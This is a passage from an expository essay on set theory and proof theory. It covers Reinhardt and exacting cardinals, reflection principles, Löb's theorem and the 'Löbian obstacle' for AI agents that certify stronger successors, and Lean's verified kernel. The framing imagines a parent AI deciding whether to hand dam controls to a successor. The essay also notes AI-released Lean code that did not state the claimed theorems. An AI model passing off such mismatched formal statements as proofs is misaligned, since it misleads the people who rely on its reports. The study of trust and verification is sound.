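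McCallum tries to construct the representatives that Kunen obtained from the axiom of choice. He uses forcing, a technique for enlarging a model of set theory, to add well-orderings of the stages V(κ₀), V(κ₁), V(κ₂) and so on that fit together under j. Given a sequence in λ, he uses further embeddings to find a copy of it below each κₙ, where he can use a well-ordering to choose a representative of the copy's class. From some n on, these choices are supposed to agree closely enough to determine a representative for the original sequence. The rest of Kunen's proof would then work.

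Any proof of this kind has to fail for V(λ+2), or it would also refute ZFC + I0. McCallum explains why this one does, in response to an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft. The construction needs j to act on relations between members of V(λ+2) and j's own restriction to V(λ+2), and that restriction belongs to V(λ+3). This answers an obvious objection to the strategy, but it doesn't show that every step works.

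The least secure step comes at the end, where McCallum carries out Kunen's argument in a structure that, as he acknowledges, may not satisfy all of ZF and may not fully preserve the elementarity of j. He states that it preserves enough of both, but does not check what each of lines 6 to 10 requires. Woodin, Goldberg and Schlutzenberg commented on early drafts, but McCallum credits them in the acknowledgements with helping to define a new kind of large cardinal, not with endorsing the proof.

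McCallum's record is also a reason for caution. McCallum (2017) announced a proof of Kunen's theorem in ZF in *The choiceless cardinals are inconsistent*, but Goldberg still described the question as unanswered in 2021. In September 2026, eight months after the new preprint, at least one specialist, Osinski, still wrote that no inconsistency of Berkeley cardinals with ZF had arisen.

AI systems have begun to solve old problems about the axiom of choice, though not this one so far. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results. One of them, a proof by OpenAI's model that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice, answers a question more than a century old. The principle states that if a set A can be mapped onto a set B, then B can be matched one-to-one with a subset of A. Karagila, who specializes in the axiom of choice,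 wrote in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026) that he found the accompanying paper so muddled that he declined to work through it. He did not assess the Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, lists this result under logic but includes nothing on Reinhardt cardinals. That omission does not show that the model tried the question and failed.

### Exacting cardinals

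Set theorists are still proposing axioms close to Kunen's bound. Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke recently introduced exacting cardinals, which are compatible with choice. A cardinal λ is exacting if every stage V(ζ) beyond λ has a part X with two properties. First, X contains λ and every member of V(λ), and the same first-order statements about members of X hold in X as in V(ζ). Second, there is an elementary embedding j from X into V(ζ) with j(λ) = λ and a critical point below λ. By a lemma of Osinski, one can always choose an X with only λ members.

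Kunen's proof works here through line 7. X contains a suitable function f, and j(f) takes the value κ on some sequence s from J. But there are more than λ sequences of ordinals below λ, and X has only λ members, so X might not contain the sequence t whose terms j sends to the terms of s. If it doesn't, j(t) is undefined and line 8 fails.

Exacting cardinals imply that some sets are not definable from ordinals, written V ≠ HOD. No other traditionally studied large cardinal compatible with choice implies this. Osinski reports that if certain combinations of exacting and other large cardinals are consistent, they refute Woodin's HOD conjecture, roughly the claim that HOD is close to V when V contains large enough cardinals. That conjecture is part of a programme that, if it succeeded, would show that the hierarchy without choice is inconsistent. So whether exacting cardinals are consistent with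 other axioms matters more than whether they are consistent alone.

Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) describes a meeting where Aguilera debated the two new notions of infinity. He believed they had grand consequences, but added, "We just don't know what they are yet."

### The check

A series of accepted axioms gives little support to the axiom that is its natural limit. Each earlier axiom in this series embeds V into a class M that omits the set J. Reinhardt's axiom is the first in which M is all of V, and so must contain J. When the parent judges a similar proposal, it should look for something that every earlier axiom in the series leaves out, and try to derive a contradiction from including it.

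For an axiom just below a known contradiction, the parent should follow the proof of that contradiction until it fails and record which object is missing. This is the function f for I0 and the sequence t for exacting cardinals. The parent must then check whether any other axiom of the successor supplies that object. For example, an embedding of V(λ+2) is as safe as I0 in ZF but contradictory in ZFC.

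A successor that gives up choice to accept a Reinhardt cardinal proves that choice is false, so it does not reason in a strengthening of ZFC. This may matter less than it seems, because Gödel's work on choice implies that ZF proves every statement about natural numbers that ZFC proves. If "this act is safe" is such a statement for the dam, the successor can still prove safe every act that ZFC could.

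The parent should not hand the gates to a successor that relies on an embedding of V(λ+3) or anything stronger until specialists have settled whether McCallum's proof is correct or someone has formalized it in Lean. If the successor relies only on an embedding of V(λ+2) in ZF, the parent has to decide whether it trusts ZFC + I0.

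## Adding a theory's trust in itself, or in a successor

Frege's extensions, Quine's classes, Martin-Löf's type of all types and Reinhardt's embedding were all new objects. A parent can also make a stronger successor by adding a statement about its own theory T, namely that T is consistent or sound. Whether this can lead to a contradiction depends on whether T is sound and on which theory the statement is about.

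Con(T) is the weakest such addition. The soundness schema for T has the axiom "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A. It implies Con(T), because A can be 0 = 1. The uniform schema has the axiom "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)" for each condition A(x). Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that the uniform schema is stronger than the plain one.

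### If T is sound

If T is sound, then every axiom of the form "if T proves A, then A" is true, because either T proves A and A is true, or T doesn't prove A and the condition fails. The enlarged theory therefore has only true axioms and proves only true sentences, including Con(T). The same argument covers the uniform schema, and one can repeat it for the enlarged theory.

A weaker assumption about T is enough to avoid contradictions. A theory is reliable about halting if every program it proves to halt does halt. (Logicians call this Σ₁-soundness or 1-consistency.) If T is reliable about halting, T with its soundness schema is consistent.

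1. If T proves A, then T already proves the axiom "if T proves A, then A". If T does not prove A, the axiom follows from the true statement that a search for a T-proof of A never halts.
2. Suppose that T with the schema is inconsistent. A proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, so T refutes the claim that certain searches never halt, although none of them does.
3. T then proves that a program which runs these searches side by side, and stops when one of them succeeds, will halt. It never halts, so T is not reliable about halting.

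The enlarged theory is also reliable about halting, by much the same argument. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) therefore assumes only that T is reliable about halting when it defines the sequence T, T + Con(T) and so on.

The uniform schema can contradict T even when T is reliable about halting. For example, T could be PA plus the false axiom that some program never halts although PA proves that it does. This theory is still reliable about halting, but its uniform schema implies that every program PA proves to halt does halt, which contradicts the axiom.

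### If T is merely consistent

The theory mentioned earlier, which we can call U, consists of PA and the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. U is consistent if PA is. But every PA proof is also a U proof, so U proves its own inconsistency, and adding Con(U) produces a contradiction.

If T is consistent, adding Con(T) to it produces a contradiction exactly when T proves its own inconsistency. Such a T proves the false statement that a search for a contradiction in T will halt.

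U is artificial, but some theories that logicians study for their own sake have a related defect. Certain theories of truth, which add a predicate "is true" to arithmetic, prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for some condition A, but also prove that some number fails to meet A. Such a theory can still be consistent. But if it also proves that it proves every case, adding the uniform schema makes it inconsistent, because the schema gives "every number meets A". *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) requires that a theory of truth be consistent with its own reflection principles before we trust it.

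### If the schema is about the theory that contains it

The axioms added so far were about T, the theory before the addition. Gödel's coding also lets us define a theory S that consists of PA and, for each sentence A, the axiom "if S proves A, then A". Although PA is sound, S is inconsistent, because by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence A. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if S proves L, then A".

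1. S proves: if S proves L, then S proves A. (Suppose S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then A". S also proves "S proves L", because it can check the proof. From these two it proves A.)
2. S proves: if S proves A, then A. (This is one of its axioms.)
3. S proves: if S proves L, then A. (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. S proves L, because line 3 is equivalent to L.
5. S proves that S proves L, by checking the proof just given.
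6. S proves A, from lines 3 and 5.

The argument that the schema for T is safe to add does not apply to S. That argument first assumed that the theory the axioms are about was sound, then added the axioms. The axioms of S are about a theory that already contains them, so nobody can establish its soundness before adding them.

The derivation needs only a self-referential sentence, the ability to combine proofs, and the ability to verify that a proof exists. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge have both abilities if "S proves" is read as "the agent knows". They also have the axiom "if the agent knows A, then A", so they become inconsistent once their language admits sentences like L. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics for agents that can reason about such sentences.

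### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build their own successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their draft, describes "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve building highly similar agents, so that the pattern repeats. They studied proofs because relying on statistical tests leaves a small independent chance of catastrophe in each self-modification, and these chances accumulate over many modifications. Proofs from true axioms add no such chance.

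Suppose the parent at the dam has proved that its successor performs an act only if it has a proof in S that the act is safe, where S includes the parent's theory, T. To conclude that the successor's acts will be safe, the parent needs to prove in T, for each act, that if S proves the act safe, then it is safe. Suppose it can do this for some act a.

1. T proves: if T proves that a is safe, then S proves that a is safe. (S has all of T's axioms, which T can verify.)
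2. T proves: if S proves that a is safe, then a is safe. (This is the supposition.)
3. So T proves: if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that a is safe.

The parent can therefore endorse the successor's future proofs that an act is safe only if T already proves the act safe. For example, if it could endorse future proofs that opening every gate during a flood is safe, it could already prove that itself. If T proved the whole soundness schema for S, it would prove every sentence. So a consistent parent cannot prove the soundness of any successor at least as strong as itself, even an exact copy, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

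Weaver (2013) shows in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the obstacle also affects simpler kinds of delegation. A machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory, T. When the assistant reports that it has proved an act safe, the machine cannot infer that the act is safe. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. The machine may also have a short argument that a proof exists when the proof itself is too long to write out. Designers can solve both problems by also letting the machine act when it proves that T proves the act safe. But this rule does not help if the machine can prove only that "the act is safe *or* T proves it safe", and cannot prove either half.

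Even checking a stronger successor's proofs line by line fails, because the parent lacks the additional axiom and cannot verify the first line that uses it.

### Repeating the addition

Designers who change the licensing rule rely on their own belief that T is sound. The same belief justifies adding consistency statements to T one after another. Alan Turing studied such progressions in his doctoral thesis in the late 1930s. Stage 0 is T, and each later finite stage adds the statement that the previous stage is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent.

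Turing proved that whenever a program never halts, some progression starting from PA proves this by stage ω + 1. He considered the theorem "of no value" (quoted in Walsh 2021, *On the hierarchy of natural theories*), even though it applies to many open problems, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts.

A consistency statement refers to a theory through a description of its axioms, and different descriptions can fit the same axioms. Let p be a program that never halts, and consider the list that contains the axioms of PA and also, if p halts, the axiom 0 = 1. Since p never halts, this is exactly the list of PA's axioms. But the statement that the list is consistent implies that p never halts, because otherwise 0 = 1 would be on it. Turing's progression introduces such a contrived description of PA at stage ω + 1. Nobody has reason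 to accept the resulting consistency statement without first knowing that p never halts, and if p did halt, the statement would be false.

So a successor whose only new axiom is "T is consistent" may have gained an arbitrary claim about some program. The parent should check that the axiom describes T by plainly listing T's axioms.

Turing conjectured that repeating the soundness schema would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024), Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 but proved that it holds for the uniform schema. The paper gives simpler proofs and determines how many stages are needed. For any true sentence that begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating groups of "for every" and "for some", some progression of length ωⁿ + 1 proves it. Length ωⁿ is not enough for some true sentences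 with 2n groups. The progression again has to be chosen to suit the sentence. No single progression proves all the truths of arithmetic, because a machine can list the theorems of any given progression but cannot list all these truths.

With natural descriptions, the number of stages needed to reach a theory does reflect its strength. The process can also have a natural end. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* mentions a hierarchy of reflection principles for truth that yields no new theorems beyond the ordinal Γ₀, which is large but countable.

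### Does accepting T commit one to its soundness?

Feferman held that people who accept a theory have implicitly accepted more than it proves, and that reflection principles make those further commitments explicit. If he was right, an operator who uses T to run the dam has no good reason to refuse a successor that adds only the soundness schema for T.

Łełyk and Nicolai argue for this view without assuming it. Their argument uses two principles about what accepting a theory of arithmetic commits a person to.

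- *Invariance.* If a very weak theory proves that one can efficiently turn every proof in T into a proof in T′, then accepting T′ carries all the commitments of accepting T.
- *Reflection.* If a very weak theory proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits one to "every number meets A".

Together the two principles imply the uniform schema, though neither mentions soundness. Fix a condition A. Let T′ be T with an extra axiom for each pair of numbers n and m: "if n codes a T-proof of A(m), then A(m)". T already proves each extra axiom, because if n codes such a proof, T proves A(m), and if not, T proves that it does not. So T′ proves nothing new, and by invariance, accepting T′ brings no commitments beyond those of accepting T. But the extra axioms are all axioms of T′, so by the reflection principle, accepting T′, and therefore accepting T, commits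 one to the uniform schema for A, which states that for all n and m, if n codes a T-proof of A(m), then A(m).

One can resist the argument by rejecting the second principle. A person might accept each of infinitely many axioms without accepting the generalization, because theories like PA sometimes fail to prove the generalization. For example, a finitist may accept a weak theory because it captures all finitary reasoning. The uniform schema proves more than that theory does, so the finitist has grounds to refuse it.

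A second difficulty is that a commitment can be a bad one. The two principles commit anyone who accepts U, which includes the axiom that PA is inconsistent, to a contradiction. Defenders can reply that nobody should accept U, and that a logician can explore it without accepting it, just as Reinhardt proposed studying his embedding without accepting it. But then we can use the argument only to work out what follows from accepting T, not to support T itself.

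For an agent, the finitist's position is harder to maintain. A parent that opens a gate because it has a proof in T treats that theorem as true, and its rule requires it to do the same with any safety proof it may find. An operator who installed the rule therefore already relies on the truth of T's theorems about safety. Adding the schema does increase the risk somewhat, because if T has a contradiction whose shortest proof is too long to find, the parent may never reach it, whereas the successor needs only a short argument that such a proof exists.

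### Ways round the obstacle

A parent can prove that a sufficiently weaker theory is sound, as ZF can for PA. It could then delegate to a successor that uses the weaker theory, but if every generation does this, the theories keep losing strength. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, examine how long this can go on. There is an infinite computable sequence of sound theories, all at least as strong as PA, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. But a parent needs to prove more than consistency to trust its successor's proofs. Call a theory 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "every number x has a number y related to it", where the relation is checkable. There is no infinite computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. The uniform schema implies 2-consistency,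 so there is also no infinite computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the uniform schema for the next.

Such a sequence does exist if the theories need only be consistent. Albert Visser constructed one, and Łełyk and Walsh give a version in which theory n consists of the uniform schema for theory n + 1, unless some number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. In that case, theory n is just a weak base theory.

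1. If ZF is inconsistent, the sequence reaches the base theory after finitely many steps, and ZF proves that everything built up from there is consistent. So ZF proves: if theory 0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.
2. If theory 0 were in fact inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem this is impossible if ZF is consistent.
3. So theory 0 is consistent. Theory 1 is too, because theory 0 could verify a contradiction in it and would then prove that contradiction itself, and likewise for each later theory.

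The drawback is that each theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction uses the same device and proves the same false theorem, which makes it a poor basis for controlling real equipment such as a dam.

Their second construction proves nothing false. It adds to arithmetic a constant k, whose value the axioms don't fix, and replaces the soundness schema with axioms of the form "if k > 0 and this theory proves A(k), then A(k − 1)". These axioms are true for every value of k, by induction. When k is 0, they hold because the condition k > 0 is false. If all the theory's axioms are true when k is n, then its theorems are too, so A(n) is true whenever the theory proves A(k). This is what the new axioms require when k is n + 1. If a successor proves that an act is safe for k steps, its parent can now infer that the act is safe for k − 1 steps,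 provided that k is positive. The theory never proves that k is positive, so every guarantee retains this condition.

Weaver adds a new notion, "assertible", to the theory. From A one may infer that A is assertible, but no general axiom allows the reverse inference, and the logic drops the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. The theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and designers can permit an act once the theory proves it assertible that the act is safe. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. Consistency is again not enough, because the theory built on U is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, which would permit every act. For a successor that acts on its own, Weaver needs nested layers of assertibility, whose number is unspecified and drops by one with each generation. He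 thinks it unlikely that the problem as posed has any standard solution, and suggests the simpler option of letting the successor search for proofs but not act.

Giving an agent unjustified trust in its later self does not work well either. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because at each moment it trusts its later self to do it.

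More recent work no longer uses proof as the standard. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, accepts approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and consider agents that maximize expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance.

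Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its results depend only on how it behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can get the same result by behaving as the modified version would. This is nearly trivial, since no decision is left for a later self to make. Their main theorem is about an agent that makes one decision at a time and does not know what it will do later. The same conclusion holds for this agent, but only for modifications that change a single later decision, and under strong assumptions. One assumption is that the agent values its later choice as highly as if it already knew the best option, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present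 their results as sketches.

Trust in this sense also depends on the agent's own beliefs. An agent that wrongly considers an axiom harmless may not want to modify a successor that uses it. The theorems therefore show how an agent could remain stable, but not whether a stronger theory is consistent.

### How this differs from a new existence axiom

If T + Con(T) is inconsistent, then T proves its own inconsistency. T was therefore already unreliable, and rejecting the stronger theory would not have fixed it. When adding an existence axiom leads to a contradiction, the fault is usually in the axiom alone. Kunen's theorem, for example, gave no reason to doubt ZFC, and Frege's comprehension is consistent without Basic Law V.

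The grounds for accepting the two kinds of addition also differ. Some existence axioms have been proved consistent relative to the old theory, as choice has for ZF and Wang's classes have for NF. Con(T) cannot have such a proof in T. If T proved "if T is consistent, so is T + Con(T)", then T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. We accept Con(T) because we believe that T is sound, or at least reliable about halting. The soundness of ZFC, by contrast, would not make a Reinhardt cardinal any more likely to exist.

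The additions also differ in what they can prove. However many times one adds consistency statements to ZFC, the resulting theory, if consistent, will not prove that every projective set is measurable. This is because Gödel's constructible universe, a model of ZFC with the same natural numbers and hence the same truths of arithmetic, contains a projective set that is not measurable there. Proving that all projective sets are measurable takes an axiom such as the existence of Woodin cardinals. But if the successor only needs to prove that certain control programs never reach a dangerous state, the parent should ask whether Con(T) is enough before considering anything stronger. Adding a strongly inaccessible cardinal to ZFC also lets one prove Con(ZFC), but anyone who accepts the cardinal for that purpose takes on the risk of assuming an entirely new object.

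## What a consistency proof does and does not settle

The parent's trust in its own theory T does not support an axiom that brings in new objects. The best evidence designers can offer for such an axiom is a proof that the successor's theory is consistent. Gödel's theorem implies that any such proof has to assume something, and what it assumes depends on whether it uses a model, an interpretation or normalization.

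### Models, interpretations and normalization

A theory is consistent if it has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms are true, because the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. Anyone who relies on a consistency proof based on a model has to believe that the model exists. The model for Hume's Principle consists of the natural numbers and all collections of them. The obvious model for ZFC is V(κ) for a strongly inaccessible κ, but ZFC can't prove that such a κ exists.

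An interpretation of S in T translates every proof in S into a proof in T. It requires less trust than an argument that depends on T being true, because T only has to be consistent. The translation is mechanical, so a very weak theory of arithmetic can usually verify it. Gödel used this method to prove that adding choice cannot make ZF inconsistent. He defined the constructible sets in ZF and showed that they satisfy every axiom of ZFC.

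But an interpretation also guarantees less. ZFC can interpret ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. Even if this theory is consistent, it proves a falsehood, as does U, the corresponding extension of PA. A model whose numbers are the ordinary natural numbers would rule this out, because every arithmetical theorem of the theory would then be true.

A normalization proof shows that one can simplify every proof until it contains no detours, and that no simplified proof ends in a contradiction. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by a method of this kind in 1936. He assigned an ordinal to each proof and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, there is no proof of a contradiction. The ordinals he used lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The rest of the argument is elementary, so the reader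 only has to trust that no sequence of these ordinals decreases forever. Goodstein's theorem depends on the same fact. The normalization of System F depends on a much stronger comprehension axiom, and Martin-Löf's faulty normalization proof depended on a type of all types.

### The regress

Carneiro's proof of Con(ZF) in Lean's type theory may not reassure someone who doubts ZF. The standard consistency proof for this type theory interprets types as sets and assumes that ZFC with strongly inaccessible cardinals is consistent. That set theory is stronger than ZF. Adding another inaccessible cardinal above the others gives a theory that proves the previous one consistent, but the new theory also needs justification.

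The chain cannot return to its starting point. Suppose that A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(A), where both contain elementary arithmetic.

1. A proves: if A is inconsistent, then B proves that A is inconsistent. (B can check the contradiction.)
2. A proves: B proves that A is consistent. (A can check B's proof of Con(A).)
3. So A proves: if A is inconsistent, then B is too.
4. A proves that B is consistent, so A proves Con(A). By Gödel's theorem, A is inconsistent.

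Anyone judging a successor has to accept some theory without a consistency proof. A relative consistency proof that uses only weak methods is valuable because it lets that theory be the parent theory.

### Lean's verified kernel

Every Lean proof must be checked by a fairly small program called a kernel. Since October 2026, Lean has come with an additional kernel called con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the consistency proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

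Here "consistent" means that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of definitions and theorems with their proofs. The model follows an earlier one by Carneiro, in which each type is a set and each term of that type is a member of it. The empty type ⊥ becomes the empty set, so no accepted environment contains a proof of ⊥.

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, and more work could not have removed this assumption. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's rules allow, and Lean could prove without assumptions that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, Lean would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Carneiro recalls in *Lean4Lean* that his model needs only ZFC with n strongly inaccessible cardinals, for each n. Each Lean proof mentions finitely many universes, so it requires only finitely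 many of these cardinals.

Given this assumption, the proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel that would let it accept a contradiction. Lean's soundness bug of July 2026 was a mistake of this kind in the official kernel, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). There have also been worries about Lean's rules for nested inductive types, which Breitner considered exaggerated in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The proof shows that if the rules con-leche implements led to a contradiction, set theory with the inaccessible cardinals would be inconsistent too. The verified program checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

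The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Checking the same proof with independently written kernels makes this less likely. Having con-leche check the proof about itself would add little, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof.

The theorem also applies only to con-leche's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the library that handles large numbers, could make the compiled program accept something the source code would reject. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved in Lean that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. If a user runs both programs, an error of this kind goes unnoticed only if it affects both compiled programs in the same way.

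No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because a, b and c can all be 0. Of about 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, some 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. At the dam, con-leche could guarantee that a proof of "this act is safe" is correct, but not that "safe" describes the real river.

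The theorem about con-leche also concerns only consistency. Bresolin and Mamino prove a stronger result about Lean's theory, that a sentence of second-order arithmetic is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in ZFC with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. An operator who trusts what that set theory proves about numbers can therefore trust what Lean proves about them.

In his first attempt, which he began in July, Breitner had Claude write a checker that justified each of its steps in a simple set theory. Each accepted proof would have come with its own certificate, but this would have proved nothing about the checker in general. He gave up this approach because the certificates made the checker too slow. A parent can check each such certificate in its own theory, so it doesn't have to prove the successor's theory sound, which Löb's theorem prevents it from doing. But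 certificates are available only if the parent's theory can justify every step, so they don't help with a theorem that requires a stronger axiom.

### The case for large cardinals

A successor may use cardinals much larger than the strongly inaccessible ones. Goldberg writes that one can only hope to develop the theory of such a cardinal until it would be unreasonable to doubt its consistency. He thinks set theorists have achieved this for an initial part of the hierarchy, but they do not agree on how far that part extends.

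Part of the evidence comes from inner models. A measurable cardinal is the critical point of an elementary embedding of V into some class M. If there is one, there is also a smallest kind of model of ZFC that contains one. Set theorists understand this model in great detail and know, for example, that the continuum hypothesis holds in it. John Steel and others extended such constructions to Woodin cardinals, so a contradiction there would have to be hidden in structures that people have studied level by level. But these constructions assume that the cardinal exists, and if that assumption is contradictory, so is the detailed theory of the model. The analysis is therefore some evidence of consistency, because experts have looked closely where a contradiction would probably appear, but it is not a proof. As of the early 2020s, set theorists had no comparable models for supercompact cardinals.

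Another part comes from the ordering of theories by strength. One theory is at least as strong as another if its consistency implies the other's. Logicians can construct theories that are not comparable in this way, but nearly all the theories that set theorists study for their own sake are. This holds even for the axiom of determinacy, which states that in every infinite game in which two players take turns naming natural numbers, one of them has a winning strategy. Determinacy contradicts the axiom of choice and has no obvious connection with large cardinals, yet Hugh Woodin proved that ZF with determinacy is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is. Peter Koellner counts this kind of convergence as evidence for the axioms on both sides. Steel has stressed that, as natural theories get stronger, they prove more about arithmetic without contradicting one another.

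But the theorems that establish the ordering only compare one theory with another, and would still hold if both were inconsistent. Joel David Hamkins has also argued that set theorists tend to call a theory natural only when it fits the linear order, and has proposed examples that don't. The large cardinal hierarchy without the axiom of choice also appears highly ordered, but almost all of it is inconsistent if McCallum's announced proof is correct.

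Finally, set theorists have used large cardinal axioms for decades without finding a contradiction. Jack Silver's early work on measurable cardinals may have begun as an attempt to refute them, but it produced a rich theory instead. Woodin has predicted that nobody will ever find a contradiction in ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals. Solomon Feferman argued that the mathematics used in science needs no more strength than PA, so the success of applied mathematics hardly tests large cardinals. The evidence comes mainly from the work of specialists, just as the evidence for Basic Law V came mainly from theorems that did not need it. Still, these specialists do use the large cardinal axioms, and some have tried to refute them. The evidence is much better for measurable cardinals than for the axioms near Kunen's bound.

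### Ruling out short contradictions

A parent that cannot prove its successor's theory T consistent might instead prove Con(T, n), the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, even a weak theory of arithmetic proves Con(T, n) for each particular n, by checking every text of at most n symbols. But the number of these texts grows exponentially with n. There are already about 10³⁰ texts of 100 binary digits.

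Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T has much shorter proofs of Con(T, n). *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the answer, most of which Pudlák found himself. For a large class of theories that includes PA and ZF, T proves Con(T, n) in a number of symbols bounded by a polynomial (a fixed power of n, such as n³). A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for these, though not for all its formulas. T can then show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that the rules preserve truth, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction.

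There is also a lower bound. For some ε greater than 0, every T-proof of Con(T, n) has at least n^ε symbols. Friedman used a sentence like the earlier one about a googolplex of symbols, but with n in place of the googolplex. If T is consistent, every T-proof of this sentence has more than n symbols. The sentence follows quickly from Con(T, m) for some m that is at most a fixed power of n, so Con(T, m) cannot have a very short T-proof either.

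These T-proofs would not reassure anyone who doubts T, because an inconsistent T also proves every Con(T, n). A proof of Con(T, n) is useful when it is carried out in a weaker theory S that one already trusts. Pudlák conjectures that for every S there is a consistent T for which S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n). A stronger form of the conjecture is that S lacks such proofs whenever T proves Con(S).

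If the stronger form is true, a parent with theory T has no polynomial-length proofs that T + Con(T) is free of contradictions up to length n. For example, if the shortest such proofs had n^(log₂ n) symbols, ruling out contradictions of up to 1,000 symbols would take about 10³⁰ symbols. Timothy Chow draws a similar consequence in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) for someone who trusts only a weak theory and cares only about proofs of feasible size. Any proof one could show this person would rule out only contradictions in PA much shorter than the proof itself.

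Some unprovable axioms don't cause this difficulty. Pudlák presents a result of Pavel Hrubeš, who constructed true axioms that a theory S of a certain kind cannot prove. For each n, S still has a proof, of length polynomial in n, that adding these axioms allows no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. Freund and Pakhomov found a less artificial example in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), using a weakened consistency statement that PA does not prove.

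Relative consistency proofs also help here. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) shows that if S has polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency, and a certain weak theory of arithmetic proves "if S is consistent, so is S with the new axiom", then S also has polynomial-length proofs of the enlarged theory's bounded consistency. The parent could check those proofs itself if the polynomial is small enough in practice.

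Pudlák's conjecture was still open in late 2026. Monroe lists it as open and notes that its general form, for sound theories, holds if and only if there is no optimal propositional proof system. An optimal system's shortest proof of any tautology (a propositional formula that is true in all cases) would be at most polynomially longer than the shortest proof in any other system. *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) explains that few results about whether optimal systems exist are known without further assumptions.

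A proof of the conjecture would also show that P does not equal NP, which means that a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can check quickly. Suppose that P = NP. Then a computer could quickly decide whether T has a contradiction of at most n symbols, where n measures the problem's size. One could build a single theory S whose axioms are the true statements Con(T, n), for all theories T, each with the computation that verifies it attached. A computer could recognise these axioms quickly, and S would have polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) for every consistent T, which would refute the conjecture.

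On November 24, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) states that P versus NP itself remains unsolved. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks solving P versus NP will need new methods.

### Inconsistent but reliable for short proofs

Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that an inconsistent theory can be reliable as long as its proofs are short. A simplified version of his example adds the word "feasible" to PA, with three axioms: 0 is feasible; if x is feasible, so is x + 1; and a certain enormous number θ is not feasible. Induction does not apply to conditions that contain the new word, since otherwise the theory would quickly prove every number feasible. The theory is still inconsistent, because applying the second axiom θ times, starting from 0, proves that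 θ is feasible.

Let θ be a trillion, and take a proof that applies the second axiom to at most a million particular numbers.

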